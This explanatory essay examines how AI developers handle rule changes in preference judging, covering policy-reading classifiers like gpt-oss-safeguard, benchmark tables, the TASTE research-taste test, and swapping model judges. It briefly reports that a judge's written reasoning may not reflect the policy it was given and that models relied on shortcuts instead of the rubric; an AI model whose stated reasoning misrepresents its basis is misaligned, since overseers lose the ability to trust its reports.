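A developer may start using new rules before it publishes them. Anthropic published a new constitution, which describes the values and behavior it wants from its Claude models, in January 2026. But Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user had gotten Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document in late 2025, and that Anthropic had confirmed using it in training. Anyone who used the publication date to separate old judgments from new ones could therefore misclassify some of them.

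*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and rank responses. A revision could therefore change which answers the training rewards. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) applies to general-access models and notes that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so Anthropic may be training models to several standards at once. It is unclear whether Anthropic relabeled or discarded comparisons collected under earlier principles.

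THE Journal reported in September 2026, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that Microsoft had not yet used its draft code in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Old judgments that rewarded finishing the task anyway would then be wrong. Because Microsoft knows about the change in advance, it could have raters judge the same response pairs under the current instructions now and under the new ones later.

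Developers keep revising their written rules. In early November, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that OpenAI had updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Relabeling old comparisons after every revision would be expensive.

### A judge that reads the rules

The alternative is to give a language model the current rules each time it makes a judgment. gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A developer changes the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI has also released teen safety policies, on topics such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, as prompts for the existing model. gpt-oss-safeguard classifies texts instead of comparing answers, but a developer could use the same approach to choose between two answers.

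OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which lets the company change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. But reasoning about every text takes a lot of computing power, and in some launches it used as much as 16% of the total. To reduce this, OpenAI has small classifiers choose which texts the Safety Reasoner examines.

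In the main test in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once. A model got credit for a text only if its labels matched the reference labels under every policy.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
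| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| Larger version before safeguard training | 32.5% |
| Smaller version before safeguard training | 32.1% |

These figures look low partly because a mistake on any one policy makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were, but if there were five and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

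The test measures whether a model can apply several rules to one text, but it does not directly measure whether the model's verdicts change when the rules do. To find out, a developer could have people label the same texts under an old policy and a new one, then give the model each policy in turn. The developer should score the texts whose correct verdict changed separately from the rest. If a new policy changes the correct verdict on 10% of texts, a model that ignored the change but made no other mistakes would still be right 90% of the time.

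Old labels can also distort tests of these models. When OpenAI tested models on a moderation dataset from 2022, it used its internal policies and adapted one of them to account for later changes. Without this adjustment, a model could have lost points for correctly applying a rule newer than the labels. Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% on F1, and GPT-5 Thinking scored 79.8%. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

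OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer might therefore use a rule-reading model right after a change, when it has few new labels, and go back to a trained reward model once it has enough.

### Rules still need interpretation

One objection is that a model also learns how to interpret rules from earlier people's judgments. OpenAI first trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. If those experts had counted surgical photographs as graphic violence, the model might keep doing so under a rewritten policy that used the same phrase. The results above are consistent with this objection, since models given the same policies scored anywhere from 32% to 52%. Differences in ability probably explain much of that gap, but the written rules alone did not determine the verdicts.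 Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to see how it interpreted a rule, though OpenAI warns that this reasoning may not reflect the policy it was given.

Letting the model write its own criteria does not avoid the problem. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of Qwen3-Max, a large language model, in judging answers rose by 0.6 to 3.2 points on three benchmarks when it first wrote criteria based only on the question. They then trained a smaller model to do the same, using about 5,700 comparisons from a public dataset. The training rewarded criteria that led the model to score the preferred answer higher, so the criteria could pass on the old raters' preferences, although a developer can read and edit them.

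*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of research judgment, provides a clearer example of a model misapplying a rule. It measured how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion pair favored the same proposal 77% of the time.

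Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question about AI safety. The scoring rubric told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The AI models saw the same rubric, but when two proposals responded to the same question, that question appeared to drive 42% of the models' predictions, judging by their explanations. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain amounts to about three more correct predictions.

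One reply to the objection is that a few worked examples can show a model how people apply a rule. Activation reward models, for instance, gained about 4 points from a dozen examples of a criterion. Baig and colleagues tested this by giving five models the rubric, examples of researchers' preferences, or both. The table shows how often each model chose the proposal the researcher preferred.

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
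|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |

The rubric helped all five models, by an average of 7 points. Adding examples to the rubric helped two models and hurt three, for an average change of zero. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Examples may work better for a well-defined criterion than for expert taste. The test is small, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

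### Replacing the model judge

When a developer replaces the model that applies its rules, the new model makes every judgment from that day on. By contrast, a pool of human raters with Mechanical Turk's half-life would take more than three and a half years to lose 90% of its members. The effects of replacing the model are also hard to predict, since the loss can depend on which model replaces which, as it did when Gu and colleagues swapped AI raters.

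A developer that still has access to an old model can run it on new pairs alongside its replacement, which isn't possible with a rater who has left. But comparing the two models doesn't show which is closer to human judgment. Suppose the old model agrees with people on 75% of pairs, and the new model disagrees with the old one on 20%. The new model's agreement with people could be anywhere from 55% to 95%, depending on how often people agree with it on the pairs where the two models differ.

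A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of what people prefer. In August 2026, Fable 5 scored highest on TASTE, at 60%. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Replacing Fable 5 with any of these three newer models would probably have given a developer a worse judge of safety proposals.

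Even Fable 5's lead could be partly luck. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently on every pair, the best would have scored about 60% on average. The strongest evidence against pure luck is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that the researchers who labeled the proposals spent long enough on each one to form a considered opinion. The commenter calculated that they spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A model that analyzed the proposals more thoroughly might differ from the researchers' labels for good reasons.

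*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring results instead of agreement. Models designed a series of experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. So AI models can be excellent at designing experiments even though they have done poorly at predicting which proposals researchers prefer. A developer that wants a judge to represent people's preferences has to test whether the judge agrees with people.

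Writing preferences down can make it easier to replace the model that applies them. The weights a developer fits for each rater work only with one reward model's features, but any language model can read a written description. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize a user's past choices in words and gave the summaries to other models. The summaries improved performance by 0.76 to 8.70 points, depending on the task and the model reading them. Because the gains varied so much, a developer cannot assume that a new judge will use the same description as well as the old one did.

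The developer needs to test every replacement on the same set of human-judged pairs. Reusing the pairs makes it possible to compare successive judges on one scale, just as repeated questions do for legislators.

This set should be larger than TASTE. If two judges disagree on 20% of pairs, 92 pairs are enough to reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about 13 points, but detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630. The developer should also give each judge every pair in both orders, because reversing the order on TASTE changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The pairs should be kept out of training data, or a new model could score well by having learned the answers. Sherburn does not release TasteVal's tasks for this reason.

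The labels on a fixed set can also go out of date. After a rule change, raters need to judge the affected pairs again under the new text. Having current raters rejudge a random sample at each replacement would also show whether the labels still represent their judgments. Otherwise, the developer might reject a judge because its choices differ from those of raters who left years ago, even though they match those of the current raters.
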